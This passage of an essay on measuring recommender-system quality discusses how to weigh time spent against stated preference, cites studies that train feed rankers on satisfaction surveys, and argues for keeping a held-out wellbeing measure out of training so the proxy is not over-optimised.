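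When time and preference still conflict, the most useful evidence is usually which version people choose after using each for several weeks. They should be shown how much time they spent with each version, and neither should be preselected. Habit and ignorance are then unlikely to explain the choice. The choice can still differ from what people would endorse on reflection, especially with a feed, so the designer also needs to ask whether they are glad of how they spent the time.

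Preferences that change with use are harder to interpret. Of those who chose to keep Bing, 57% said they had got used to it. One test is to switch people who have come to prefer version B back to version A. If they still want B, they have probably learned something about it, but if they come to prefer A again, they may simply like whatever they used last. In that case, their preferences give the designer little reason to favour either version, and she might as well choose the faster one. Lerman recommends following people over time because algorithms may reshape what people value.

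### Keep one measure out of training

Once a company has a good satisfaction score, it will be tempted to train its system on that score. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) does so with answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?". Few people answer, so the system has to estimate the missing answers.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on how well people say a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. Facebook now promotes videos with high predicted scores and demotes those with low ones. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%.

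This is probably a real improvement, but the survey has become a proxy, and the system can now raise the score in two ways that don't help users. It can favour videos that the model overrates, which is a substantial risk when more than a third of the model's predicted matches are wrong. New survey answers will reveal this problem. The system can also favour videos that people rate highly but don't benefit from, such as clips that match a user's interests perfectly but keep them up until 3 a.m. Repeating the survey won't reveal this second problem, because its question doesn't cover whether users benefit.

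The company therefore needs a held-out measure, one it doesn't use to train or tune the system. In this invented example, it trains on ratings of single videos and asks a small random group of users the next day whether they were glad they had spent the time.

| | Average video rating (used in training) | Glad of the time spent (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3.6 | 50% |
| Version 2 | 3.9 | 56% |
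| Version 3 | 4.2 | 49% |

By the ratings alone, version 3 is the best. The held-out answers suggest that the company should have stopped at version 2.

A held-out measure has to be about something other than the objective, but companies may be inclined to choose one that closely tracks it. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions by how well the answers predicted whether people would come back the next day. Asking how likely people were to return for similar posts raised prediction accuracy from 78% to 83%, while asking whether the video had been worth their time didn't raise it at all. Meta's researchers built the first question into the ranking, which makes sense if the goal is to keep users. But a question chosen because it predicts return visits is a poor check on whether those visits are good for people. The question about whether the video was worth their time would be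 a better check, as long as nobody trains the system on the answers.

In a 14-day test of the new ranking, people reported content and pressed "not interested" less often. These results are encouraging but not fully independent evidence, because the model also uses signs of negative feedback as inputs. The researchers acknowledge that such a short test can't establish long-term value to users.

Even a held-out measure becomes less reliable if a team uses it to pick the winner of every experiment, because choosing the highest score from hundreds of versions is also a form of optimisation. It stays reliable longer if the team checks it rarely and uses it only to block a release.
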